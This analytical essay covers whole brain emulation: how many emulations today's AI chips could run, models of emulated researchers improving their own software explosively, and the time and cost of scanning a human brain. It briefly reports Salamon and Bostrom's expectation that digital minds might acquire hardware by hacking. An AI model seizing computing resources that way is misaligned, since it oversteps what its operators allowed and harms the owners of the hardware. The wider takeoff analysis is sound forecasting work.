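How suddenly emulation would arrive depends on how long good enough hardware has already been available, so a forecast of the date isn't enough to predict this. Someone who thinks neuroscience might take another century should expect the 2010 pattern. But if they think an emulation has to simulate the brain's chemistry, they should expect hardware to come last and the start to be slow, whenever it happens.

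### What today's chips could run

Companies have bought a large amount of computing power to run AI since 2010. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, as estimated earlier, the equivalent of 40 million H100s could run 2,000 emulations in real time.

Forty million H100-equivalents is about right for the number running at the end of 2026. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, up from 16 million in September and around 12 million in mid-2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, which would raise the mid-2025 total to about 31 million. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, total sales should reach roughly 50 million by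 the end of December 2026. Chips take a few months to install, so about 40 million should be running by then.

The "H100-equivalent" is an imperfect unit here because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while the number of chips an emulation needs depends mostly on memory. The two measures happen to roughly agree for some newer chips. For example, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and has 192 gigabytes of memory, 2.4 times as much as an H100.

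The number of chips in the world is much better known than the number each mind would need.

| What one mind requires | H100s per mind | Minds on 40 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations per second | 15 | 2.7 million |
| One byte of memory per synapse | 2,100 | 19,000 |
| Five-compartment neurons, efficient program | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 10^22 operations per second | 150 million | about a quarter of one |

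The figure of 10^15 is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, from a 2020 report, of the computing power needed to match what the brain can do. The table uses the H100's speed at general arithmetic. The chip is about 15 times faster at matrix multiplication, and at that speed 40 million of them would run about 40 million such minds.

But Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to do the brain's work by any method, including methods that don't copy anyone's brain. A faithful copy has to store the brain's synapses. Even at one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses, it would fill the memory of 2,100 chips, and the world's chips could hold at most 19,000 copies. To fit millions of copies, engineers would have to compress each one so much that it no longer recorded every connection separately.

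The last row, 10^22 operations per second, is Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for a model that follows electrical states inside each cell, and it is also near the middle of the range in Sandberg's simulation. On that assumption there is no overhang today. The richest project in the simulation has a billion dollars for computing, which rents about 57,000 H100s for a year at $2 per chip per hour. If an emulation needs 20,000 chips, that is enough for nearly three, so such a project already has enough hardware, and scanning or modelling will come last. If an emulation needs 10^22 operations per second, the same project has less than a two-thousandth of the computing power it needs. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate the gap would take about thirty years to close.

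No single project controls the world's chips, either. OpenAI had the most among the leading AI developers at the end of 2025, with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That would run 87 emulations. OpenAI was using about half of this capacity to serve customers, so it could have run perhaps 43 without turning any customers away, and only by stopping all its other research. At five times real time, if that speed is achievable, 43 emulations would do the thinking of about 215 people, which would make a useful research department but a smaller one than OpenAI already has.

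### Spare at what price?

The count of 2,000 is based on every AI chip in the world being available, but most of them are already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Anyone who wanted to run emulations would have to outbid the current users or take the chips from them.

Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, expect digital minds to multiply until they fill the available hardware, whether their owners buy it or the minds get it by other means, such as hacking. They expect the buying to stop when a new mind would earn less than its computing costs. An emulation on 20,000 chips would be far too expensive, since even at five times real time its work costs about 40 times as much as a senior researcher's. A mind that needed only 15 chips would cost $30 an hour and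 would easily earn more than that. The number of chips per mind therefore determines both how many minds would fit on the hardware and whether anybody would pay to run them.

On Sandberg's measure, a million dollars today rents 57 chips for a year, enough to run about 0.003 of an emulation. That is near the bottom of his range for cases where hardware is the limiting factor, even though the world has enough hardware to run 2,000 emulations. A first emulation in 2026 would be a major scientific event, but running it would cost roughly $330 million a year, far more than its work would earn. A government or company might still run dozens at a loss if it expected their research to pay off later.

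This would change if the first emulation came later. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the same work will be about 320 times cheaper by 2048. The same emulation, with no improvement in its software, would then cost about $125 an hour to run in real time, or roughly a million dollars a year, the price at which Sandberg expects emulations to begin competing with people. Memory has been getting cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, so the date might be later. Each decade after that would cut the cost by another factor of 14. If the first working emulation arrived then, its owners could afford to copy it immediately.

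## Could emulated researchers improve their own software explosively?

Copying an emulation until the chips are full produces one jump. Any further growth on the same chips must come from the loop in which emulations make their own software more efficient. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) describes this loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that anyone has spent improving the design. The hardware base, h, is the project's computing power. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

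The project therefore has h·e researchers, who add h·e researcher-years to the stock every year:

ds/dt = h·e(s)

Shulman held h fixed in the short run. He didn't say how e depends on s, and he didn't solve the equation.

### Three kinds of growth

A simple assumption is that e = c·s^a, where c is a constant and the exponent a measures the returns to software research. If a is 1, doubling the accumulated research doubles efficiency. If a is 1/2, doubling efficiency takes four times the accumulated research.

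The solutions are easier to read when written in terms of T = s₀/(h·e(s₀)), where s₀ is the stock of knowledge when the emulations start work. T is the time the first emulated workforce would need to put in as many researcher-years as the project had used before the emulations started.

- If a is below 1, s = s₀[1 + (1 − a)t/T]^(1/(1−a)). Knowledge keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.
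- If a is exactly 1, s = s₀e^(t/T). Growth is exponential, with a doubling every 0.69T.
- If a is above 1, s = s₀[1 − (a − 1)t/T]^(−1/(a−1)), which becomes infinite at t = T/(a − 1).

The dividing line is at 1 because when a is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last one, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time. When a is higher, the research needed grows more slowly than the workforce, so each doubling comes sooner.

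Suppose 2,000 people took five years (10,000 researcher-years) to build the method, and the project then runs a million emulated researchers. If their labour simply adds up, they can repeat the effort in 0.01 years, so T is 3.65 days. The table shows how long they would need to fit more minds onto the same hardware.

| Returns to research (a) | 10 times as many minds | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
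| 1/4 | 13 years | 13,000 years | 13 million years |
| 1/2 | 66 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 8.4 days | 17 days | 25 days |
| 2 | 2.5 days | 3.3 days | 3.5 days |

Every row starts with the same million researchers, so the enormous differences come entirely from a.

In the bottom row, efficiency becomes infinite after 3.65 days, which can't happen. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that the equations of gravity also produce infinities, and that physicists take these to mark the limits of the theory. Likewise, a growth model can fit well for a while and fail near the date of its infinity, when some factor it leaves out becomes important. Some economists choose their equations so that knowledge can never become infinite in finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because a model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful.

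One of the missing factors is the time each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on self-improving AI, replaces the smooth curve with separate rounds. If a round can never be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. Capability can become infinite only if the rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Making each round half as long as the last is enough, as in Yudkowsky's four-year series. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

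This rules out infinite capability but not a fast takeoff. If every round takes a week and adds the square of the current capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million in five weeks.

The length of each round still matters a great deal. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but the reaction took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Having to test each change for months would slow an emulation project in a similar way.

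### Does ten times the hardware cause an explosion?

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require e to be "a very specific function of s", and a different function for each value of h. He claimed that with ten times more hardware than the amount that gives steady doubling, software improvement would explode immediately.

This isn't quite right in the power-law version, because h appears only in T. Ten times the hardware divides every time in the table by ten and leaves a unchanged. When a is 1, any amount of extra hardware only shortens the doubling time. With ten times as much, a project whose efficiency doubled every year would double it every five weeks, which is much faster but still exponential. If a is 1/4, the first tenfold gain would take 1.3 years instead of 13, but a hundredfold gain would still take 1,300 years. Shulman may have meant only that doubling would be much faster,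 since a doubling time of five weeks would look explosive to anyone watching.

There is a better case for his claim if we add the human staff, whom his equation leaves out. With L human researchers,

ds/dt = L + h·e(s)

When there are few emulations, humans do most of the work, so more efficient software hardly changes the total. If a is 1, the same 2,000 people, with 10,000 researcher-years behind them, would need five years to double efficiency on their own. The doubling takes 4.4 years with 200 emulations to help, two years with 2,000, about four months with 20,000, and about 13 days with 200,000. The first tenfold increase in hardware roughly halves the time, while the last cuts it more than ninefold. This version of the model explains Shulman's claim, in the summary of his post, that software improvements add little research power when the hardware base is small.

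More hardware could also matter if the value of a changes along the way. If a long stretch of poor returns comes before a richer one, a small project might spend decades on the poor stretch, while a project with 1,000 times the hardware might get through it in weeks. But returns could also run out. Sandberg gives the standard equation for growth with a ceiling K, X′ = r(K − X)X, in which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off. With a ceiling like this, extra hardware makes growth end sooner without raising e any higher.

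The million researchers are a large assumption. At 20,000 H100s each, they would need 20 billion chips, 500 times as many as are running today. Today's chips could run about 2,000 emulations. Working in real time, those would take five years to repeat the original effort, the same time the humans took. Shulman's scenario starts later, when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire. He expected that a government could then run many millions of copies at once. How any project would obtain the machines is a separate problem.

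### When a million researchers get in each other's way

A million researchers could repeat 2,000 researchers' five years of work in 3.65 days only if they were 500 times as productive. Productivity rarely grows in proportion to a group's size, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The economist Charles Jones represents this loss with an exponent λ, so that the output of L researchers is proportional to L^λ. If λ is 1/2, then 500 times as many people are only about 22 times as productive, and repeating the work takes about 2.7 months.

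Repeating the same research effort also need not produce the same improvement. Another 10,000 researcher-years double s, which doubles efficiency if a is 1 but raises it by only 41% if a is 1/2.

The losses slow the process and also make runaway growth harder to reach. If s counts the research actually achieved, the loop becomes ds/dt = (h·e)^λ, and runaway growth requires λ·a to be above 1. With λ at 1/2, a has to be above 2, and ten times the hardware makes the process only about three times faster.

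*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the same condition from Jones's own equation. If A is the efficiency of the software and C the available computing power,

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β. As in Shulman's model, the amount of hardware affects the speed and has no influence on whether the condition holds.

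### Savings in a mind nobody understands

Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude at first, but thought further savings would soon become much harder to find. A few insights would bring large savings, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements. In the model, a would start high and then fall.

Yudkowsky doubted the large early savings. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he compared the task to emulating a bird. He argued that claiming to make the copy thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it works goes much further than claiming to copy the whole bird. He thought that anyone who understood a mind well enough to do this could write an AI outright. Hanson answered that the first emulation would carry far more detail than it needed, which can be checked against the estimates of what an emulation requires.

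Suppose the first emulation models the brain's chemistry, at 10^25 operations per second, but simple spiking neurons, at 10^18, turn out to be enough. The computation required could then fall by a factor of ten million. Engineers could achieve much of that reduction by trial and error, removing one process at a time and keeping each change that leaves the emulation's behaviour intact. They would need to learn which details don't matter, but not how the rest produce thought.

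Suppose the first emulation is the efficient version that runs on 20,000 H100s. A faithful copy needs at least 2,100, so engineers could reduce the hardware only about tenfold. To go further, they would have to merge or discard connections, which probably requires knowing what the connections do. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger in this case. Hanson's early gains are therefore plausible if the first emulation is wasteful, but much less so if its makers had to remove the waste to get it running.

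Inefficient early software leaves more room for improvement, but it also means that fewer emulated researchers fit on the hardware to do the improving. If software can't get below 2,100 chips per mind, today's 40 million chips hold at most 19,000 copies, whether the project begins with 2,000 emulations or with one. That would be a very large laboratory, but it would need more chips or a different kind of mind to keep growing.

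Shulman thought emulated researchers could build the different kind of mind. He asked Hanson to imagine studying the relevant work for 100 years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed, and asked whether a month would still be too short for them to build a superhuman AI by hand. Fitting a century into eight hours requires running at about 110,000 times real time. The estimated ceiling for present chips is roughly five times real time, and at that speed the studying alone would take 20 years.

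But Hanson added that, regardless of speed, researchers could experiment on the emulations themselves to find out how human minds work. They could stop an emulation, record every signal, change one connection and run the same minute again, which nobody can do with a living brain. So a project might begin without understanding the mind and learn how it works faster than neuroscience ever has. He still expected redesigning minds to be very hard, though he allowed that a much richer society might manage it.

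### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that the first emulations might improve quickly, for instance by representing neurons more coarsely. But he sees no reason to expect those improvements to be powerful and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy discoveries are made first, and even smarter researchers would still face the harder ones that remain.

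Thorstad cites evidence from several fields. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Agricultural research spending in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more people and money.

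These figures show that research gets harder, but Shulman's model already includes that. In the model, one more researcher-year raises efficiency by a fraction a/s, which shrinks as knowledge accumulates, even in the case where growth becomes infinite. The outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

On this test, the semiconductor example favours the other side. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings over those years while effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would also have doubled their number. That puts *a* at around 5, far above the dividing line.

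Applying this number to emulations would be rash. Chips have improved faster than almost anything else, their improvement required new factories as well as ideas, and many forecasters think it is ending. Nobody can measure the returns to emulation research until emulations exist, and the closest substitute, estimates for AI software, has its own problems. Still, research getting harder would rule out explosive improvement only if it got harder fast enough.

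Sandberg reports a more pessimistic regularity, Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of investment. Exponentially growing effort therefore brings findings at a steady rate. Whether that would stop the loop depends on how much each finding raises efficiency. If each one lets the hardware run a fixed number of extra minds, efficiency might follow e = e₀[1 + ln(s/s₀)], where e₀ is the starting efficiency. The million researchers would then become about seven million in the first year, but only about ten million after ten years.

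But if each finding cuts the computation needed to run a mind by the same percentage, a logarithmic number of findings gives a power law in s, and the software could still improve explosively. Many software savings do multiply this way. If one programmer halves the number of synapse updates and another halves the computation per update, the total computation falls to a quarter.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather prediction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cautions that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This problem of scale hardly affects the first stage of an emulation takeoff, where output is measured by counting human minds, but it applies once a project tries to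 make those minds cleverer.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns concerns that later stage. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He infers that brain designs don't become drastically harder to improve as they get better, though he admits this is difficult to quantify. He argues that if evolution could keep finding improvements blindly, intelligent designers should find them much faster, and would speed up further as they became more intelligent. He expects any self-improving mind either to get stuck early or to grow rapidly, with few cases in between.

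The argument applies only in a limited way to an emulation project's first months, because evolution was changing what brains could do, while the project would be trying to run an unchanged brain on fewer chips. Unlike Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, the emulated engineers also couldn't rewrite their own design at will, because they would have inherited an evolved brain with no record of how it works.

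### Steps that have to wait

The 3.65-day figure also doesn't account for serial bottlenecks. At real-time speed, each of the million researchers lives through only 3.65 days, whereas the original team had five years to learn from one result before trying the next. If serial bottlenecks took up 10% of those five years, they would take six months at real-time speed, however many researchers there were, and still about five weeks at five times that speed.

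Yudkowsky, who otherwise argues for rapid takeoff, explains this problem well. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Intel could hire twice as many researchers but doesn't, which suggests to him that many of the most valuable discoveries depend on ones it hasn't yet made. He thinks an extra decade is worth far more to science than extra people.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) reply to a list of possible limits that Sandberg had posted to a mailing list. They accept that some experiments can't be hurried by running many at once. But they point out that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of good researchers, not about the slowness of nature. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limit set by its staff and the limit set by its experiments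 at the same moment, so more researchers should be able to find faster ways of experimenting.

Yudkowsky gives a more concrete version of the argument, observing that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. This suggests that researchers are the scarce resource, except at facilities such as telescopes and particle accelerators, where the instruments are scarce and run around the clock.

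This is a fair reason to think that faster or more numerous researchers would help in many fields, but it doesn't show by how much. A laboratory that closes at night might get twice as much done with sleepless staff and then be limited by its equipment. In emulation research the equipment is mostly computers, which helps, but every trial needs a running emulation, whose subjective time passes only as fast as the hardware can run it.

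Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an AI whose software proves too complex to improve could still move to hardware 1,000 times faster. This option is weak for emulations because communication between chips soon limits the speed of a single mind. Their whole argument also assumes an AI that understands its own design, whereas the first emulations, as copies of brains, need not understand theirs. And they set a low bar for success, since they would call even a century-long rise to 1,000 times human ability "an explosion of sorts".

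### What copying changes

Emulation would remove some of the waste in human research. Yudkowsky points out that society has to train every scientist separately and can't copy its best ones. A project could train one emulation for a year, then copy it 1,000 times, and could choose whom to copy. Shulman relies heavily on this, because his enlarged workforce would consist of copies of exceptional people and be far more able on average than the team that built the first emulation. He expected this higher ability to outweigh a good deal of diminishing returns.

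Other kinds of waste would remain. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and they decided each move by a vote. They played far better than their strongest member could have alone, and Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky blames this partly on the narrow channel between human minds, since the players could only describe their ideas to each other in words. (He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.)

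Emulations would have the same difficulty at first. Copying a whole mind is easy, but moving one thought from one mind to another requires knowing how brains store thoughts. A thousand copies would all remember what their original had learned, but each would have to explain its later discoveries to the rest.

Yudkowsky suspects that human science scales badly mainly because of its institutions, and that machine minds needn't share the problem, though he says the sociology of science isn't his field. An AI with a different design might avoid it, but emulated people would keep their rivalries, their need for recognition and their reluctance to give up old theories.

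Copies of one person would also tend to think of the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes, at least until their experiences diverged. They could therefore lose more to duplicated work than a human team of the same size. A project could reduce this loss by emulating many different people, but each additional person would require another brain scan.

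## How long does it take to scan a brain?

One of today's best electron microscopes, running day and night, would take roughly 190,000 years to scan a human brain. A project with enough money could finish far sooner by using many microscopes to image different pieces of tissue at the same time. But some of the chemistry takes weeks, however many microscopes the project buys.

### From tissue to wiring map

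Technicians first fix the tissue by pumping preservative chemicals through the brain's blood vessels at death, which locks the cells in place. They then remove the brain and cut it into pieces. The next step depends on the microscope.

For electron microscopy, researchers stain each piece with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible. A machine then cuts the piece into sections tens of nanometres thick and images them one at a time. Some machines instead image the exposed face of the block, remove a thin layer and image the next. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculate that the cutting alone would take 200 automatic cutters under two days for a mouse brain and more than eleven years for a human one.

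Expansion microscopy needs much less cutting. An ordinary light microscope blurs together points less than about 250 nanometres apart, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so researchers enlarge the tissue. They soak it in a gel that holds its proteins in position, soften the tissue and add water, which makes the gel swell in every direction. Repeating the process can make a sample 16 to 24 times larger in each dimension. At 24-fold expansion, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 480 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

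Schons calculates that a human brain expanded that much would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh around 19 tonnes. It would have to be imaged under the microscope in pieces, and Collins and colleagues point out that nobody yet has a good way to cut it up, before or after expansion.

Either way, the result is a vast stack of images. Software aligns them and follows each neuron from one to the next, but it sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges several into one by mistake. Following an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) for one millimetre through images 20 nanometres apart takes 50,000 steps. If the software makes one mistake every 100,000 steps, it will make about 50 on an axon ten centimetres long. People then have to find and correct the mistakes, which neuroscientists call proofreading.

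### What each method shows of a synapse

To emulate a brain, researchers need to know how strongly each synapse acts on the next neuron, as well as where the synapses are. Electron microscopy shows a synapse's shape in fine detail, including the tiny sacs that hold its signalling chemicals. Shape gives some information about strength, and Schons cites an experiment on mouse cortex in which a synapse's size predicted its strength. But different receptor proteins look alike under an electron microscope, and so do many of the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires. Researchers can tag particular proteins for electron microscopy, but only one or two in each section of tissue.

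Expanded tissue can take many more labels. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a method that images the tissue's structure and selected proteins together. Its developers used one label for the sending side of a synapse and two others to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also labelled gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which are hard to find with electron microscopy alone. Another team has made more than 20 proteins visible in one sample by staining and imaging it repeatedly.

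Each extra round of staining takes more microscope time, and nobody knows how many proteins would need to be labeled for an emulation. The LICONN team trained software to predict the locations of some labels from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of rounds. Neither kind of microscope can show how a synapse changes with experience, because the tissue is dead.

### Working out the throughput

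The figure of 190,000 microscope-years starts from the mouse. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Divided into voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 nanometres across, that makes 5 × 10^17 of them. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once, and after allowing for downtime and sample changes they record 100 to 200 million voxels per second. At the higher rate, one machine needs

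5 × 10^17 / (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

which is about 80 years, or four years for twenty machines. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, and 80 × 2,400 is roughly 190,000.

This figure is optimistic. It doubles at 100 million voxels per second, and real projects have been slower still. Collins and colleagues used the speeds reported by three electron microscopy teams to estimate that scanning a human brain would take between 333,000 and 3.6 million microscope-years. The lowest estimate is a projection that assumes the machines run without a break.

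LICONN, as demonstrated, is no faster. It imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope would image 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. But the demonstration used a standard microscope that recorded 17 million voxels per second. ExA-SPIM, a microscope built to image large expanded samples, records 946 million, about 56 times as many. A microscope that combined ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

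No existing microscope combines ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its voxels are large, at least 1,000 nanometres wide. Even with 24-fold expansion, each would cover 42 nanometres of the original tissue, which Collins and colleagues think is probably too coarse to trace neurons. LICONN's voxels cover about 10 nanometres. To match that with ExA-SPIM, researchers would have to expand the tissue about 100-fold, or make the optics four times sharper at 24-fold expansion without slowing the imaging.

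| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 | Calculated at its best sustained speed |
| 61-beam electron microscope | 438 | 1.05 million | Speed achieved on 1 mm³ of human cortex |
| LICONN | 370 | 900,000 | Speed achieved on 0.001 mm³ of mouse brain |
| LICONN's resolution at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 | Hypothetical |
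| Expansion with layers dissolved by light | 4.7 | 11,400 | Hypothetical |

The last row is another combination that Collins and colleagues consider. The microscope images the top of an expanded sample, then ultraviolet light dissolves that layer to expose the next. The method's developers expanded the tissue only twofold, too little to trace every synapse. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough. Expansion doesn't guarantee a fast scan, since two other hypothetical combinations in their paper would need 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years.

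### A human brain in one year

Scanning a brain in one year would require 190,000 electron microscopes. At $4 million each, the price of a 61-beam model, they would cost $760 billion. Spreading the scan over five years would reduce this to about $150 billion, before maintenance.

With the hypothetical expansion microscope, a one-year scan would look much more like an ordinary industrial project. It would need 16,000 microscopes. If a factory built them in bulk, the parts might cost $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, or $0.8 to $1.6 billion in total. At the $175,000 to $250,000 that an ExA-SPIM costs today, the total would be $2.8 to $4 billion. Technicians would divide the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours handling each one. This would take about 1,000 to 2,000 full-time staff for the year, plus at least 500 more to build the microscopes. A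 three-month scan would need about four times as many microscopes and people.

These costs exclude computing. According to Schons, tracing the neurons in a mouse brain takes 1,000 graphics chips one to two years with current software. A human brain would then need 2.4 to 4.8 million chip-years, or roughly $40 to $80 billion at $2 per chip per hour. More efficient software that used 1,000 operations on each of 10^21 voxels could finish in a year on about 30 H100 chips, for around half a million dollars. Nobody has traced a large enough volume to show which figure is closer to the truth.

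Compression could make storage a manageable problem. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes), a noticeable share of the world's digital storage. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing. At the $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues give for hard disks, storing one copy compressed 128-fold would cost about $200 million.

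More money can't shorten the chemical steps in the same way. A block has to soak for about 12 hours while the first gel forms, 4 hours while the tissue softens, 2 hours while it swells, and another 12 hours for the second gel and expansion. Each round of staining adds about 4 hours. With handling and imaging, a block takes four or five days. Fixing and cutting a whole human brain, and staining the blocks several times, would probably bring the minimum to several weeks, even with unlimited equipment.

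That figure may be too low. One published protocol for roughly 24-fold expansion uses sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, rather than millimetre blocks. Chemicals soak in by diffusion, which takes about four times as long when the thickness doubles, so the thicker blocks might need weeks in each bath. Thinner sections would soak faster, but there would be about 15 times as many to handle.

### The 2023 mouse estimate, and what has changed

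In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. The plan set a goal of 10 to 15 years and estimated that proofreading alone might take 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

Later accounts of the plan differ. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) reports 20 microscopes running for about five years, $200 to $300 million for imaging, $7 to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years in all. Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024) also gives five years of imaging, while Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds the whole project to 15 years and $10 billion. The four-year figure that also circulates comes from Zanichelli and colleagues' calculation above, not from Wellcome. The difference between 80 and 100 microscope-years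 is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Estimates of proofreading costs differ more. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a figure of more than $1 billion. Wages might explain much of the gap between that figure and the estimate of $7 to $21 billion. For 100,000 person-years, the higher estimate works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person per year, whereas outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour would cost about $2 billion in total.

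The outlook for proofreading has also changed the most. A person takes about 40 hours to proofread a difficult mouse neuron, which costs $400 at outsourced rates. At that price, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $34 trillion, although most of them are small cells in the cerebellum that should be easier to trace. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise realistic shapes and reject joins that would produce implausible ones. With it, a proofreader can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. Schons compares this with about 800 under the Wellcome estimate, an 84-fold gain.

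But mapping a mouse brain in 100,000 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year, implies a rate of about 2,500 cubic micrometres per hour, not 800, which would make PATHFINDER's gain about 27-fold. At PATHFINDER's rate, a mouse brain would still take 3,700 person-years and a human brain about nine million. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on software that needs almost no correction, which PATHFINDER has only partly achieved.

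E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, gives each neuron a random combination of 18 proteins, which act as a barcode with 2^18, or about 262,000, possible values. If the software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same barcode further on. In December 2024 Payne predicted that this could make a mouse map possible within five years, with the volume imaged growing about tenfold each year. The first results, in 2025, covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, and automatic tracing was eight times more accurate than with single-colour methods. If the volume grew tenfold a year from there, it would reach a whole mouse brain around 2030.

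Barcoding would be much harder to use on a person. The neurons have to make the proteins while alive, so somebody would have to deliver new genes to nearly every neuron, probably with viruses, before the person died. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream.

So far, researchers have completed maps of only very small brains. The table shows progress as of early 2026 and is based mainly on the account by Zanichelli and colleagues.

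| Animal | Neurons | State of mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete adult maps of one female brain and one male central nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole-brain images exist; proofreading under way |
| Mouse | 70 million | Largest sample 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain; about 2% of its neurons proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | Largest sample about 1 mm³, under a millionth of the brain; 104 neurons proofread |

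The cost of mapping a neuron, adjusted for inflation, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 for zebrafish larvae. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million, although elsewhere in his essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions. He multiplies mouse costs by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

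His figure is much higher than the few billion dollars for 16,000 expansion microscopes, partly because it covers the whole process at current prices, while the lower figure is based on a microscope that nobody has built. Both figures are guesses about a task a million times larger than anything yet done in human tissue.

### Why one scan might be enough

Slow scanning does not rule out a fast takeoff, because copying an emulation requires no new scan. The working state of a detailed emulation fills about 3.5 petabytes, by the earlier estimate. A single 400-gigabit network link could copy that in about 19 hours, and 100 links could do it in 12 minutes. So even if the first scan takes ten years, the thousandth copy can start within days of the first, provided the hardware is available.

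A slow scan could even add to the hardware overhang. If computers are already good enough to run an emulation and their power doubles every two years, a project that takes five years to scan a brain instead of one could run four times as many copies when the scan is finished.

Slow scanning therefore only postpones the takeoff, unless the project has to scan again after the takeoff has begun.

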